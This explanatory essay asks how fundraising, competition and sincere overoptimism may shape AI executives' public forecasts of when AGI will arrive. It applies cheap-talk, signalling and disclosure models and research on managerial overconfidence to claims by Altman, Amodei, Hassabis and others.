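# Fundraising, hype and competitive incentives behind AI executives' timeline claims

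## The claims, the speakers and the charge of self-interest

A timeline claim is a public statement about when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a named level of ability. The heads of the largest AI companies often make such claims, and most of these executives put human-level or superhuman AI a few years away. They also raise money from investors, compete for researchers, sell to businesses and ask governments for help, and each of these audiences has more reason to cooperate if it believes the claims. Critics conclude that the public should trust the claims less than it would if the speakers had nothing to gain. Others reply that executives see new systems before outsiders do, and that independent measurements also show AI advancing fast.

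### What executives have claimed

Most of the claims concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, traces the term to 1997, when it contrasted with "expert systems", rule-based programs that work only in narrow fields. OpenAI and other companies took it up in the 2010s, but not all of them define it the same way. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has historically defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to TIME. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, point to a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft instead used a financial test of whether the system could generate $100 billion in profit. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, writes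 of "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, he asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner.

A system could pass OpenAI's test but fall well short of Amodei's, so two executives who name the same year may be forecasting different events. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), a report from the news agency AFP, contrasts some of the claims with the views of academics. Six claims from 2024 to 2026 illustrate the range.

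| Speaker | Date of claim | When | What will arrive | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | April 2024 | Around the end of 2025 | AI smarter than any human | AI Now Institute, citing Ars Technica |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | January 2025 | No year; "confident we know how to build" it | AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" | TIME |
| Masayoshi Son, chief executive of the investor SoftBank | January 2025 | "Very, very soon" | AGI, without a definition | Hanna and Bender |
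| Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind | March 2025 | In five to ten years (2030 to 2035) | AI that can match humans at any task | AI Now Institute, citing CNBC |
| Dario Amodei | By March 2025 | "As early as 2026" | Human-or-better intelligence, in AFP's paraphrase | Barfield |
| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | Possibly in one to two years (2027 or 2028) | "Powerful AI" | Amodei |

Only Musk and Hassabis gave a date after which events could prove them wrong. Altman expressed confidence about a method but gave no year. Amodei's "as early as 2026" is compatible with any later year, and he added in the 2026 essay that powerful AI "could also be considerably further out". In a passage in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he also argued that if the exponential trend continued, "which is not certain", AI would be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years.

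These qualifications tend to get lost before the claims reach the public. Fortune (2026) reported the same essay as a prediction that AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years", and called it perhaps his most explicit yet. Altman faced a similar problem two weeks after his January 2025 post, when rumours were circulating that OpenAI had already built AGI and he asked his followers to lower their expectations (Fortune, 2025). Anyone judging whether an executive exaggerated therefore needs the original wording, because any exaggeration in a headline may be someone else's.

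### How a frontier lab raises money

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. This requires enormous amounts of computing hardware and energy. According to Barfield, forecasts of AGI help to justify sums in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Google DeepMind can draw on its parent company's revenue, but OpenAI and Anthropic have had to persuade outside investors to fund them.

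They did this at first through private rounds, in which a company creates new shares and sells them privately to a small group of chosen investors. The share price multiplied by the total number of shares gives the company's valuation. According to Dina's *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (2026), investors offered in September 2026 to buy into OpenAI at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. The difference matters to existing owners because a company raising $60 billion, for example, would have to give up 5% of itself at the lower valuation and 4% at the higher one. Valuations can also change quickly. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* had put OpenAI's at $852 billion that June.

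The company had by then begun preparing for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of shares to the public, after which anyone can trade them on a stock exchange. Anthropic went public first, selling shares at $83 each on 19 November 2026 and raising $81.3 billion in the largest IPO in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares sold made up only about a twentieth of the company, which was valued at $1.5 trillion. These figures imply roughly 18 billion shares in total, so each dollar increase in the share price adds about $18 billion to the paper value of the owners' shares. The price reached $114.99 during the first day, briefly valuing Anthropic at more than $2 trillion.

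Many of those owners work at the labs, which pay staff partly in shares. This ties the wealth of ordinary researchers, as well as founders, to what investors believe about the future. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the seven co-founders plan to give away 80% of their equity, a share worth $112 billion at the offer price. That would leave them about $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average. The pledge makes greed a less convincing motive, but the founders still have an interest in a high share price, since a founder who cares about the charities also wants the gift to be large.

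### The incentive argument

The charge of self-interest has a simple structure:

1. The speaker gains if listeners believe that AGI is near.
2. The prospect of that gain shapes what the speaker says.
3. Listeners should therefore give the claim less belief than they would give the same claim from a speaker with no such stake.

The evidence for the opening premise is strong. The AI Now Institute describes AI companies' claim that AGI is near as "central to their sales pitch for investment" and argues that it keeps money flowing into computing infrastructure. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told AFP that businesses "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Son's remark in the table is the clearest case of a claim made alongside a deal, because he made it at the White House press conference announcing Stargate, an AI infrastructure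 project, where Altman also spoke. Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender apply the same argument to public spending and limits on regulation. They also argue that the term's vagueness is useful, because each company can define AGI to suit its own economic arrangements.

Some of this criticism exaggerates what executives have claimed. The AI Now Institute writes that AI firms "constantly assert that AGI is months or weeks away", but the January 2025 Altman post it cites gives no date for AGI. The dated claims in the table range from somewhat under two years to ten. Those timelines are still short enough to matter to investors, but critics who want to hold executives to their words have to quote them accurately.

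The middle premise is much harder to support. *AGI Hype*, a forum post that makes the charge, calls such talk a marketing strategy and a fundraising tool but concedes that it is "impossible to present evidence on their intentions". That probably concedes too much, since private messages disclosed in court can be evidence of what an executive believed, and so can the way a company spends its money. In a February 2026 interview, for example, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and Amodei discussed why a lab that expects AGI soon does not buy more computing power. But such evidence is scarce, and most people who make the charge infer from the existence of a motive that it influenced the claims.

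Discounting a claim means moving back towards what the listener would have thought without hearing it. The discount should be larger the more likely the speaker would have been to say the same thing if it were false. Even a listener who discounts the claim entirely still has the other evidence, which may point to an early date. People often make the mistake of treating an executive's incentive to predict a near date as a reason to expect a distant one.

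### Well founded, biased or strategic

A critic who calls an executive's timeline claim "hype" may mean that the executive is lying or only that the executive is carried away. In either case, the claim could still be correct.

The claim may be well founded, meaning that the executive has good evidence, perhaps including unpublished company results, and says roughly what an impartial person with the same evidence would say. Amodei told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. That is his own assessment, but Fortune's 2026 article also judged him largely accurate about when certain capabilities would arrive, though less accurate about their effects on the world.

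The claim may instead be sincere but biased. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge, suggested to AFP that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work at the companies betting on them. The heads of those companies would then be unusually hopeful as a group, even if each had formed the opinion honestly, long before owning a share. Hope can also distort people's judgment after they join.

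The same sorting affects the other side, since researchers who doubt the present methods have more reason to stay in universities. This makes it harder to treat academic opinion as a neutral standard. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Critics often cite this figure, but it dates from March 2025, and respondents could doubt that scaling would work while still expecting AGI soon by another route.

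Finally, the claim may be strategic, chosen for its effect on the audience. Kersting suspects that even the warnings are strategic. He says companies present the technology as so dangerous that only they can handle it, and that the public ends up dependent on them. A strategic claim can still be true. For example, an executive who privately thinks AGI could take anywhere from three to fifteen years can truthfully tell an investor that it could be three years away.

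A single forecast can reflect evidence, optimism and salesmanship at once. Suppose a company's unpublished results would lead a careful outsider to expect AGI in ten years. A hopeful chief executive reads them as pointing to six, and says on stage that it could happen in three. The forecast rests on real evidence, but optimism has shortened it by four years and salesmanship by another three. Asking whether the executive "really believes it" would not settle much, because part of the error is sincere.

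The motive also does not settle whether AGI is near. A commenter on *AGI Hype* objected that even in a world where dishonest people have every reason to predict AGI, the commenter would still expect it soon, because that expectation never depended on their word. The post's author replied that policy should not rest solely on what the industry says and should draw on research from across the field. These positions are compatible, since both direct the listener to evidence that does not come from an interested speaker.

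### What an executive's word adds

There is now a good deal of such evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model can complete with a given reliability, usually half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the horizon on largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was around an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Progress is more uneven on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom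 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The speed has also surprised careful forecasters outside the labs. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) found in March that forecasts of software ability made in January already looked much too conservative.

Anyone can read these measurements, so an executive who repeats them adds nothing. An executive might add knowledge from inside the company, and there is reason to think that some exists. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Its central estimate, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of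 1.3 to 3 times. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

Internal company data does not always support early dates. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their internal use of AI. One reconstruction from benchmark scores estimated that the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work, about twelve minutes. Naam considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of the others, but outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic has not released comparably detailed figures.

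## How much an interested speaker's forecast can tell a listener

A listener can use Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate how much an executive's forecast should change their own estimate. Suppose the listener gives AGI within five years a 30% chance, and a promotional executive would say "soon" 95% of the time if AGI were that close and 80% of the time if it were not. The executive would then say "soon" and be right in 28.5% of cases (0.30 × 0.95), and say it and be wrong in 56% (0.70 × 0.80). AGI is therefore near in 28.5 out of every 84.5 cases in which the executive says "soon", or about 34%, so the claim raises the listener's estimate by about four points. If a candid executive would say "soon" 90% of the time when AGI is near and only 20% of the time when it is not, the same claim would raise the estimate to about 66%.

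The promotional executive is slightly more likely than the candid one to say "soon" when AGI is near, but that forecast is much less informative because the promotional executive says "soon" almost as often when AGI isn't near. The ratio between the two frequencies is about 1.2 for the promotional executive and 4.5 for the candid one. By the same arithmetic, an admission against interest is informative. If the promotional executive declines to say "soon", the listener's probability that AGI is near should fall from 30% to about 10%.

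Agreement among executives adds less evidence than it seems to, because they share incentives, read the same benchmark results and listen to one another. If five promotional executives each spoke independently and all said "soon", their claims would bring the listener's estimate to about 50%. Because they don't speak independently, the fifth claim adds little to the first four.

These percentages are invented, and a real listener has to estimate them from what the speaker stands to gain. Economists have modeled how a speaker's interests shape what a listener can learn.

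### What survives when talk is free

Cheap talk is a statement that the listener cannot check and that has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff. A timeline claim in an interview comes close to this. Crawford and Sobel (1982) built the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A sender privately learns something and sends a message, and a receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The message affects their payoffs only through that action.

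Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides on company disclosure, describes a simple model in which a manager wants shareholders to invest more than the firm's prospects justify. An AI executive can take the manager's place. The strength of the executive's evidence that AGI is near is m, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. An investor who invests y loses (y − m)², and so would invest exactly m if they knew it. The executive loses (y − m − b)², and so would like the investor to put in m + b, where the bias, b, is the gap between the amounts the two prefer.

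An executive with any bias above zero has a reason not to report the evidence exactly. Suppose b is 0.05 and investors believe whatever number they hear. An executive whose evidence is 0.40 will report 0.45. If investors expect this and subtract 0.05, the executive will report 0.50 instead. The same problem arises with any exact reporting rule, so none can last.

Vague messages can last, because a small exaggeration is no longer possible. If the executive can convey only "weak", "moderate" or "strong", overstating the evidence means jumping a whole category, and that may bring in more money than even the executive wants. At the boundary between two categories, the executive must be indifferent between them. An investor who knows only the category invests its midpoint, so the executive's preferred amount at the boundary has to lie halfway between two neighbouring midpoints. If the boundaries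 are a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, this gives

aᵢ₊₁ = 2aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁ + 4b

which means that each category is wider than the one below it by 4b. With b at 1/20, that difference is 0.2. Three categories fit into the range from 0 to 1 if the lowest is about 0.13 wide, but four would need more than 1.2.

| Executive's evidence | Message | Investor's response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.13 | "Weak" | 0.07 |
| 0.13 to 0.47 | "Moderate" | 0.30 |
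| 0.47 to 1 | "Strong" | 0.73 |

An executive with evidence of 0.45 wants an investment of 0.50. The honest message brings in 0.30, which is 0.20 too little, and "strong" would bring in 0.73, which is 0.23 too much, so the executive tells the truth. When b reaches 1/4, the second category would have to be wider than the first by the whole range, so only one category is left and the investor learns nothing from the message.

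"Strong" is the message that suits the executive best, but it is also the vaguest because it covers more than half the range. Jiang's formula implies that the three messages together still remove about 81% of the investor's uncertainty, measured as variance. If the bias doubles, the executive can convey only two categories, which remove 63%. A moderate conflict of interest is therefore not a good reason to ignore a speaker.

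How much an executive's forecast tells investors depends largely on whether the response the executive wants from them varies with the evidence. Sobel (2007) points out in his lecture notes, *Cheap Talk*, that talk conveys nothing if every sender wants the same response. An executive who wants the highest possible valuation whatever the evidence is in that position. One who would later have to pay for idle data centres shares some of the investor's interest in getting the date right. A founder about to sell shares is closer to the first case than one who must hold them for a decade.

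An interested speaker's comparison of two things can be credible even when their praise of either is not. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives the example of a seller with two goods who wants the buyer to take one and has no preference about which. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same logic, an executive's forecast that AI will master programming before household chores might be credible even if the claim that it will master either soon is not. Wolitzky doubts that the result is robust, because a seller who even slightly prefers to sell one good may recommend it regardless of which is better. A company that sells coding tools but no robots has such a preference.

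### When investors and regulators hear the same claim

Executives usually make timeline claims in public, where investors and regulators both hear them. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, asked how a second listener changes what the first can believe. In one example, a firm deals with bond-raters and a union. The firm always wants a high rating and low wage demands, so neither audience can trust what it says in private. In public, an optimistic account helps with the rating but invites higher wage demands, and these opposing incentives can keep the firm honest, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline.

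Their condition is that, whichever state of the world is true, the speaker's combined payoff from the two audiences must be at least as high from telling the truth as from lying. Suppose that claiming AGI is near attracts investment but also brings strict rules, which cost the company 6 units. The investment is worth 10 units if AGI is near, but only 4 if it is not, because the company will later have to face disappointed backers. If AGI is near, the executive gains 4 units overall by saying so. If it is far off, claiming it is near would lose 2 units overall, so the executive admits that it is far off. Investors and regulators can therefore both believe the public claim, though neither could have believed a private one.

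This works only because the cost of the rules lies between the two values of the investment. If the investment were worth 10 in either case, the executive would always say "near", and if the rules cost 12, the executive would always say "far". Regulators who pay little attention to timelines therefore do not keep executives honest. Regulators who respond to a near date with subsidies and permits increase the temptation to exaggerate, because they reward the same claim that investors do.

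A second audience can also destroy credibility. An executive might speak candidly to a regulator in private if both want the country to be ready for AGI. If investors are also listening and the executive has more at stake with them, the regulator can no longer rely on what the executive says. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. A regulator in that position would learn more from a confidential briefing than from a keynote speech.

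Some speakers do best by staying vague. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion, both of whom will stay at the firm as long as neither knows who will get it. An AI executive may face a similar situation. If everyone thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI within five years, investors who need only a 20% chance will buy shares, while regulators who need a 50% chance before acting will hold off. Saying clearly that AGI is near could prompt regulation, and saying clearly that it is far off could put off investors. A statement like Sam Altman's, which expresses confidence about how to build AGI but gives no year, would suit such an executive, although an honestly uncertain person might say the same thing.

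Laboratory evidence broadly supports the theory. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov found that senders conveyed more information in games where the theory allows honest communication than in games where it does not, and that adding an audience changed communication between the sender and the original receiver.

### Costly signals and checkable facts

An executive who wants to be believed can also do something that would not be worth doing if the claim were false. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, analysed education as a signal of this kind. Talented workers can use it to show employers their ability, provided that it is easier for them to get than for others.

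A long contract for computing power could serve the same purpose for a timeline claim. Suppose that being believed is worth 10 units to the company, and that the contract costs it 3 if AGI arrives by the claimed date but 15 if AGI is late and the machines stand idle. Signing is then worthwhile only if the executive puts the chance of AGI arriving by that date above about 42%, so the contract rules out an executive who is certain AGI will be late but does not prove that the executive is sure of the claim. It is also evidence only of what the executive believes, and a sincere but overoptimistic executive would sign too. The signal is weaker still if the company can resell the capacity, would have wanted it without AGI, or can leave its investors to bear the loss.

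Speakers can often convince listeners more easily by showing the evidence. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) considers a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot falsify them. The buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to reveal everything. Suppose ten labs' systems each get a different score from 1 to 10 on a test. The lab with a 10 publishes its score. Listeners then know that a silent lab scored 9 at most, so the lab with a 9 publishes to avoid being mistaken for a worse one. The same reasoning applies to each lower score in turn, until only the lab with a 1 has nothing to gain by publishing.

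The argument assumes that disclosure has no downside for the speaker and that listeners can tell when someone is withholding information. Neither condition holds reliably in AI. Outsiders may not know which tests a lab has run, and a lab may withhold good results because they would help its competitors. Anthropic gave that reason for its redactions from METR's assessment. Missing information is therefore some evidence of weaker results, but listeners should not assume results as bad as Milgrom's buyer would.

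Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies speakers who can lie but face a penalty for it. These cases fall between talk where lying carries no penalty and disclosure of facts that no one can falsify. Legal liability is one such penalty, though Jiang notes that a "safe harbor" provision may keep it low for managers' earnings forecasts.

### Forecasters who want to look well informed

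Concern for reputation can also discourage false claims. In Sobel's 1985 model, the listener does not know whether the speaker is a friend or an enemy. An enemy may tell the truth when little is at stake so that the listener will believe it when it has the most to gain from lying. A good record on small questions is therefore less reassuring when the next claim could be worth billions.

A forecaster who cares about a reputation for accuracy can still have a reason to misreport. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows this in a model where forecasters want only to appear well informed and do not care what listeners do with a forecast. Suppose the public consensus is that AGI is 20 years away, while an expert's private evidence, taken alone, points to 10. If both deserve equal weight, the honest forecast is 15. Listeners who assume honesty can work backwards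 from 15 to the private evidence of 10. But the expert's best guess is now 15, so the expert expects evidence of 10 to look wrong by five years. The expert would rather appear to have had evidence pointing to 15, and therefore announces 17.5, the honest forecast for someone with that evidence.

A concern for reputation thus pulls forecasts towards the consensus. This is the opposite of hype, so reputation of this kind cannot explain exaggerated timelines. Once listeners understand the pull, they stop taking the exact number at face value. In one equilibrium, the expert can credibly convey only whether their private evidence points to an earlier or later date than the consensus, not by how much.

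Competition for attention can push forecasts away from the consensus. In a contest that only the most accurate forecaster wins, someone who stays near the consensus must share any victory with many others. A forecaster further out is less likely to be right but will have fewer rivals if the forecast succeeds. Under Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula for a contest with many entrants, the expert in the example would forecast about 13.8 years instead of an honest 15. They cite studies of actual forecasts whose errors fit this pattern. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines this incentive with forecasters' concern for their reputation and finds that forecasts are timid or exaggerated depending on which incentive is stronger, and honest only if the two balance.

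Forecasters who know their own ability have another reason to exaggerate. People with better information tend to depart further from the consensus, so a bold forecast can suggest inside knowledge. This explanation seems to fit the head of a frontier lab better than the contest does, because investors already suspect that the head of a lab has seen results they haven't.

All of this assumes that the outcome eventually becomes clear and that listeners compare it with the forecast. In an experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, described in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, evaluators made that comparison, and reporters were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain. That is encouraging for a subject as uncertain as AGI. But it may take years to find out whether an AGI forecast was right, and if the speaker never defined the term, listeners may still be unable to tell. Newswise, reporting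 on the study, recommends that evaluators judge experts on their accuracy after the event, not just on their advice.

### How well the models fit AI executives

In the models, the listener usually knows how biased the speaker is, but nobody knows this about an AI executive. Suppose the listener from the opening example thinks an executive is equally likely to be promotional or candid. On hearing "soon", the listener should raise the chance of AGI within five years from 30% to about 44%, and the chance that the executive is promotional from 50% to about 67%, because promotional executives say "soon" more often.

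The direction of a claim also matters when listeners are unsure of the speaker's motives. Jiang describes a 2003 model by Morgan and Stocken in which investors do not know whether a stock analyst shares their interests. In the model, the analyst can credibly convey bad news but not good news. If AI executives resemble those analysts, a listener should take a lengthened timeline more seriously than a shortened one, unless the executive has a reason to play AGI down.

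Most of the models also assume that listeners understand the speaker's incentives and correct for exaggeration, so exaggerating gains the speaker nothing on average. Real audiences are likely to include people who do not correct. Someone who mistakes the promotional executive for the candid one will move to 66% when 34% is warranted, so exaggeration then benefits the speaker. Speakers are also less willing to lie than the simplest models assume. In experiments on biased advice by Chung and Harbaugh, most subjects showed a limited reluctance to lie. Making an expert's incentives transparent could improve communication but did not guarantee unbiased advice.

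The pure cheap-talk model fits least well where companies release AI models and data, because outsiders can test a released model. Those tests can support or undermine a claim about what AI can do now, but they cannot confirm that later models will reach AGI in three years, which also depends on how fast progress continues. Listeners have to take less on trust when an executive publishes the measurements and reasoning behind a forecast. The cheap-talk model still applies when an executive gives only a date and says the reasons are confidential.

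## Sincere overoptimism among founders and managers

An executive may misread the evidence and honestly report the resulting forecast. Models of cheap talk leave out this possibility because they assume that speakers know what their evidence supports and then decide what to say about it. Optimism bias is a sincere tendency to expect one's own projects to go better or faster than they do. A listener who looks only for dishonesty will miss it, because the speaker believes the forecast.

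Overprecision is a separate error, in which people give ranges that are too narrow. Suppose the evidence supports a best guess of 2040 for AGI and an 80% chance that it arrives between 2032 and 2055. An executive who sincerely expects it in 2033 is too optimistic. One who expects it in 2040, with an 80% chance of 2038 to 2042, has the right central date but is far too sure of it.

### How far founders and managers misjudge

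New business owners tend to rate their own chances very highly. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become owners, mostly by starting or buying a firm. On average, the owners gave their own business 8.1 chances in 10 of succeeding, and a third gave it 10 in 10. They gave "any business like yours" an average of only 5.9 in 10. Earlier studies suggested that 50% to 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within five years.

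Earlier research had found that owners with more education, experience or capital had better prospects, but nine such factors together explained only about 1% of the variation in the odds owners gave themselves. Cooper and colleagues did not yet know how the businesses would fare, so the survey does not show which owners were wrong. Half the owners had already been in business for a year or more, which may justify some of their confidence. It is harder to explain why 68% rated their chances above those of similar firms and only 5% rated them below.

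The best evidence of overprecision comes from finance chiefs. Between 2001 and 2011, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 of their forecasts for *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013). Each executive predicted the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, by giving a low figure that they thought it had a 10% chance of falling below and a high figure that they thought it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The return should have landed between the two about 80% of the time, but did so only 36.3% of the time. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of past returns spanned 42.2 points.

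The period included the 2008 crash, but even in the calmest quarters only 59% of returns fell inside the ranges. The finance chiefs probably did not choose narrow ranges strategically, since they had little to gain from doing so in a survey about an index they did not control. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) examined 14,800 such forecasts and found no systematic bias toward optimism or pessimism in the central estimates, although the ranges were far too narrow. The finance chiefs widened their ranges after a miss, but someone forecasting AGI has no yearly result to learn from.

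Managers' personal investments may be better evidence of what they believe than their survey answers. Chief executives often receive options, which let them buy company shares at a fixed price. Their wealth and careers already depend heavily on the company, so a cautious executive would usually cash in some options once the share price had risen far enough. *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004) studied the heads of 477 large US companies from 1980 to 1994 and classified those who persistently kept their options as overconfident. On average, these executives earned no significant gain over the S&P 500 by waiting, which suggests that they were not acting on good inside information. They also invested 36% of their companies' additional cash flow, compared with 19% for typical chief executives, according to Stanford GSB's *Executive Hubris Distorts Investment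 Decisions* (2005).

Executives may also hold options for tax reasons, or because the board forbids them to sell. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) checked the option-based measure against detailed interviews that a consulting firm had conducted with 67 future chief executives. Those who later held their options to the final year had scored lower on analytical skill and openness to criticism. This supports using the measure as a sign of overconfidence, but only nine people held their options that long.

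An AI executive who keeps a large stake in the company therefore probably believes in it, but may still be wrong about when AGI will arrive. Malmendier and Tate also argue that overconfident executives dislike issuing new shares because they think investors undervalue the company. An executive who knew that the company's forecasts were inflated would instead be glad to sell shares at the market price. OpenAI's view in September 2026 that it was worth $300 billion more than investors were offering is consistent with sincere overconfidence, but it is also an ordinary bargaining position.

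### Bias grows where outsiders cannot check

Managers of listed companies often publish a forecast of the year's earnings, which investors can later compare with the audited figure. In *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, Rogers and Stocken (2002) examined 955 such forecasts from 600 companies between 1996 and 2000. They considered two motives for bias. Managers of financially distressed firms have an incentive to sound hopeful, to reassure investors and keep their jobs. Where a few firms make most of an industry's sales, managers have an incentive to sound gloomy so that new competitors stay out.

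Rogers and Stocken then estimated how hard each company's earnings were to predict, using signs such as disagreement among analysts. A slanted forecast is harder for outsiders to detect when even an honest one could easily be wrong. When earnings were harder to predict, the distressed firms erred further towards optimism, and the firms in concentrated industries erred further towards pessimism. In the published version (Rogers and Stocken, 2005), they also considered lawsuits and insider trading, and again found that bias depended on both the managers' incentives and the market's ability to detect it.

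AGI dates are much harder to check than earnings. The managers in the study forecast earnings about six months before the end of the financial year, and the results were audited. An AGI forecast usually has no near deadline and no agreed measure. If the pattern carries over, AGI dates leave executives more room for bias than almost anything else they forecast.

That bias need not be deliberate. Rogers and Stocken treat it as misrepresentation, but they observed forecasts and earnings, not what managers believed. Self-deception would produce the same pattern, because managers of struggling firms can sincerely hope for a recovery, and it is easier to stay hopeful when the future is hard to predict.

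A financial motive does not always distort a forecast. Rogers and Stocken cite a 1995 study by Frankel, McNichols and Wilson, which found that managers' forecasts were unbiased when their companies were seeking outside finance. They attribute this to the severe threat of lawsuits at such times. The result is relevant to AI companies selling shares, but it concerns earnings forecasts, which a court can compare with an exact figure.

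Investors in the study discounted forecasts that were better than analysts expected, but at first took bad news at face value, although it was no less biased. This weakens the case for trusting executives more when they lengthen their timelines. Stocken told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, that managers could earn trust by explaining any gap between their forecasts and the results. An AI executive could do the same by defining AGI, predicting when it will arrive and later explaining any error.

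### Who becomes a founder

The sorting that Ó hÉigeartaigh described could make founders' forecasts years earlier, even if everyone were honest and no individual's judgment were biased. Suppose the evidence as a whole supports AGI arriving in 2040, and researchers' estimates form a bell curve around that year, with a standard deviation of five years and errors due only to chance. If only the 5% with the earliest estimates founded companies, all the founders would expect AGI before about 2032. The average of the lowest 5% of a bell curve lies 2.06 standard deviations below the centre, so the founders' average estimate would be 10.3 years early, or about 2030.

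Real-world selection is weaker, because founding a company also takes money, connections and a willingness to take risks. If the correlation between expecting AGI early and wanting to found a company were only 0.3, the same share of founders would expect AGI in 2037 on average, about three years too early. Later promotions could add to the effect. Ben-David and colleagues cite a model by Goel and Thakor in which overconfident managers take large risks and either reach the top or lose their jobs, while others end up in the middle ranks.

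Recruitment may also concentrate optimism among staff. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Participants at frontier labs mentioned that "deep believers" often join from universities. If an executive's staff all give the same early date, their agreement may therefore reflect who was hired. One participant described a different pressure in universities, where academics who raise the possibility of explosive AI progress risk looking like crackpots. The interviews illustrate these pressures but don't measure them, because the sample was small and not random, with only 25 of the 182 people invited taking part.

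People who expect AGI soon are more likely to found AI companies, so founders' forecasts would be biased even if they gave away all their shares. If a founder already expected AGI by 2030, removing the financial incentive would not move the estimate to 2040.

### How commitment affects belief

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to judge evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. A founder might accept an encouraging test result at once but search a disappointing one for flaws. Each decision can seem reasonable, and the founder can honestly report the resulting belief.

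Cooper and colleagues suggest a related explanation for the owners' confidence. People tend to exaggerate the attractions of an option once they have chosen it, and psychologists have observed this in people choosing jobs, supporting political candidates and betting on horses. Founding an AI company is usually a much larger commitment than placing a bet. Statements founders made before their companies existed can help separate this effect from selection, which requires them to have already believed in an early timeline.

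People may also plan too optimistically because they concentrate on the details of their own project. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, call this the "inside view". In one experiment they describe, psychology students took an average of 55 days to finish their theses, 22 more than they had predicted. In a study of 44 chemical plants, many of them using new processes, construction cost more than twice the initial estimates. A lab that estimates an AGI date from its own research plan could make the same mistake by leaving out obstacles nobody has thought of yet.

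The speaker may not notice any of this. In another experiment that Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe, researchers asked estate agents to value a house and gave them identical information except for the listing price, which varied at random. The listing price affected the valuations, but the agents denied it. An executive's assurance that money has not influenced a forecast is similarly weak evidence, even if it is sincere.

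### Delusion or deception

Flyvbjerg and colleagues use "delusion" for honest error and "deception" for deliberate misrepresentation. They expect delusion where forecasters get little feedback and deception where forecasters gain from misleading the people who rely on them, though the two can occur together.

| | Forecaster gains from accuracy | Forecaster gains from misleading others |
|---|---|---|
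| Frequent, clear feedback | Weather forecasters: little bias | Computer game companies announcing release dates: mainly deception |
| Rare or unclear feedback | Small business owners: mainly delusion | Promoters of large rail projects: both |

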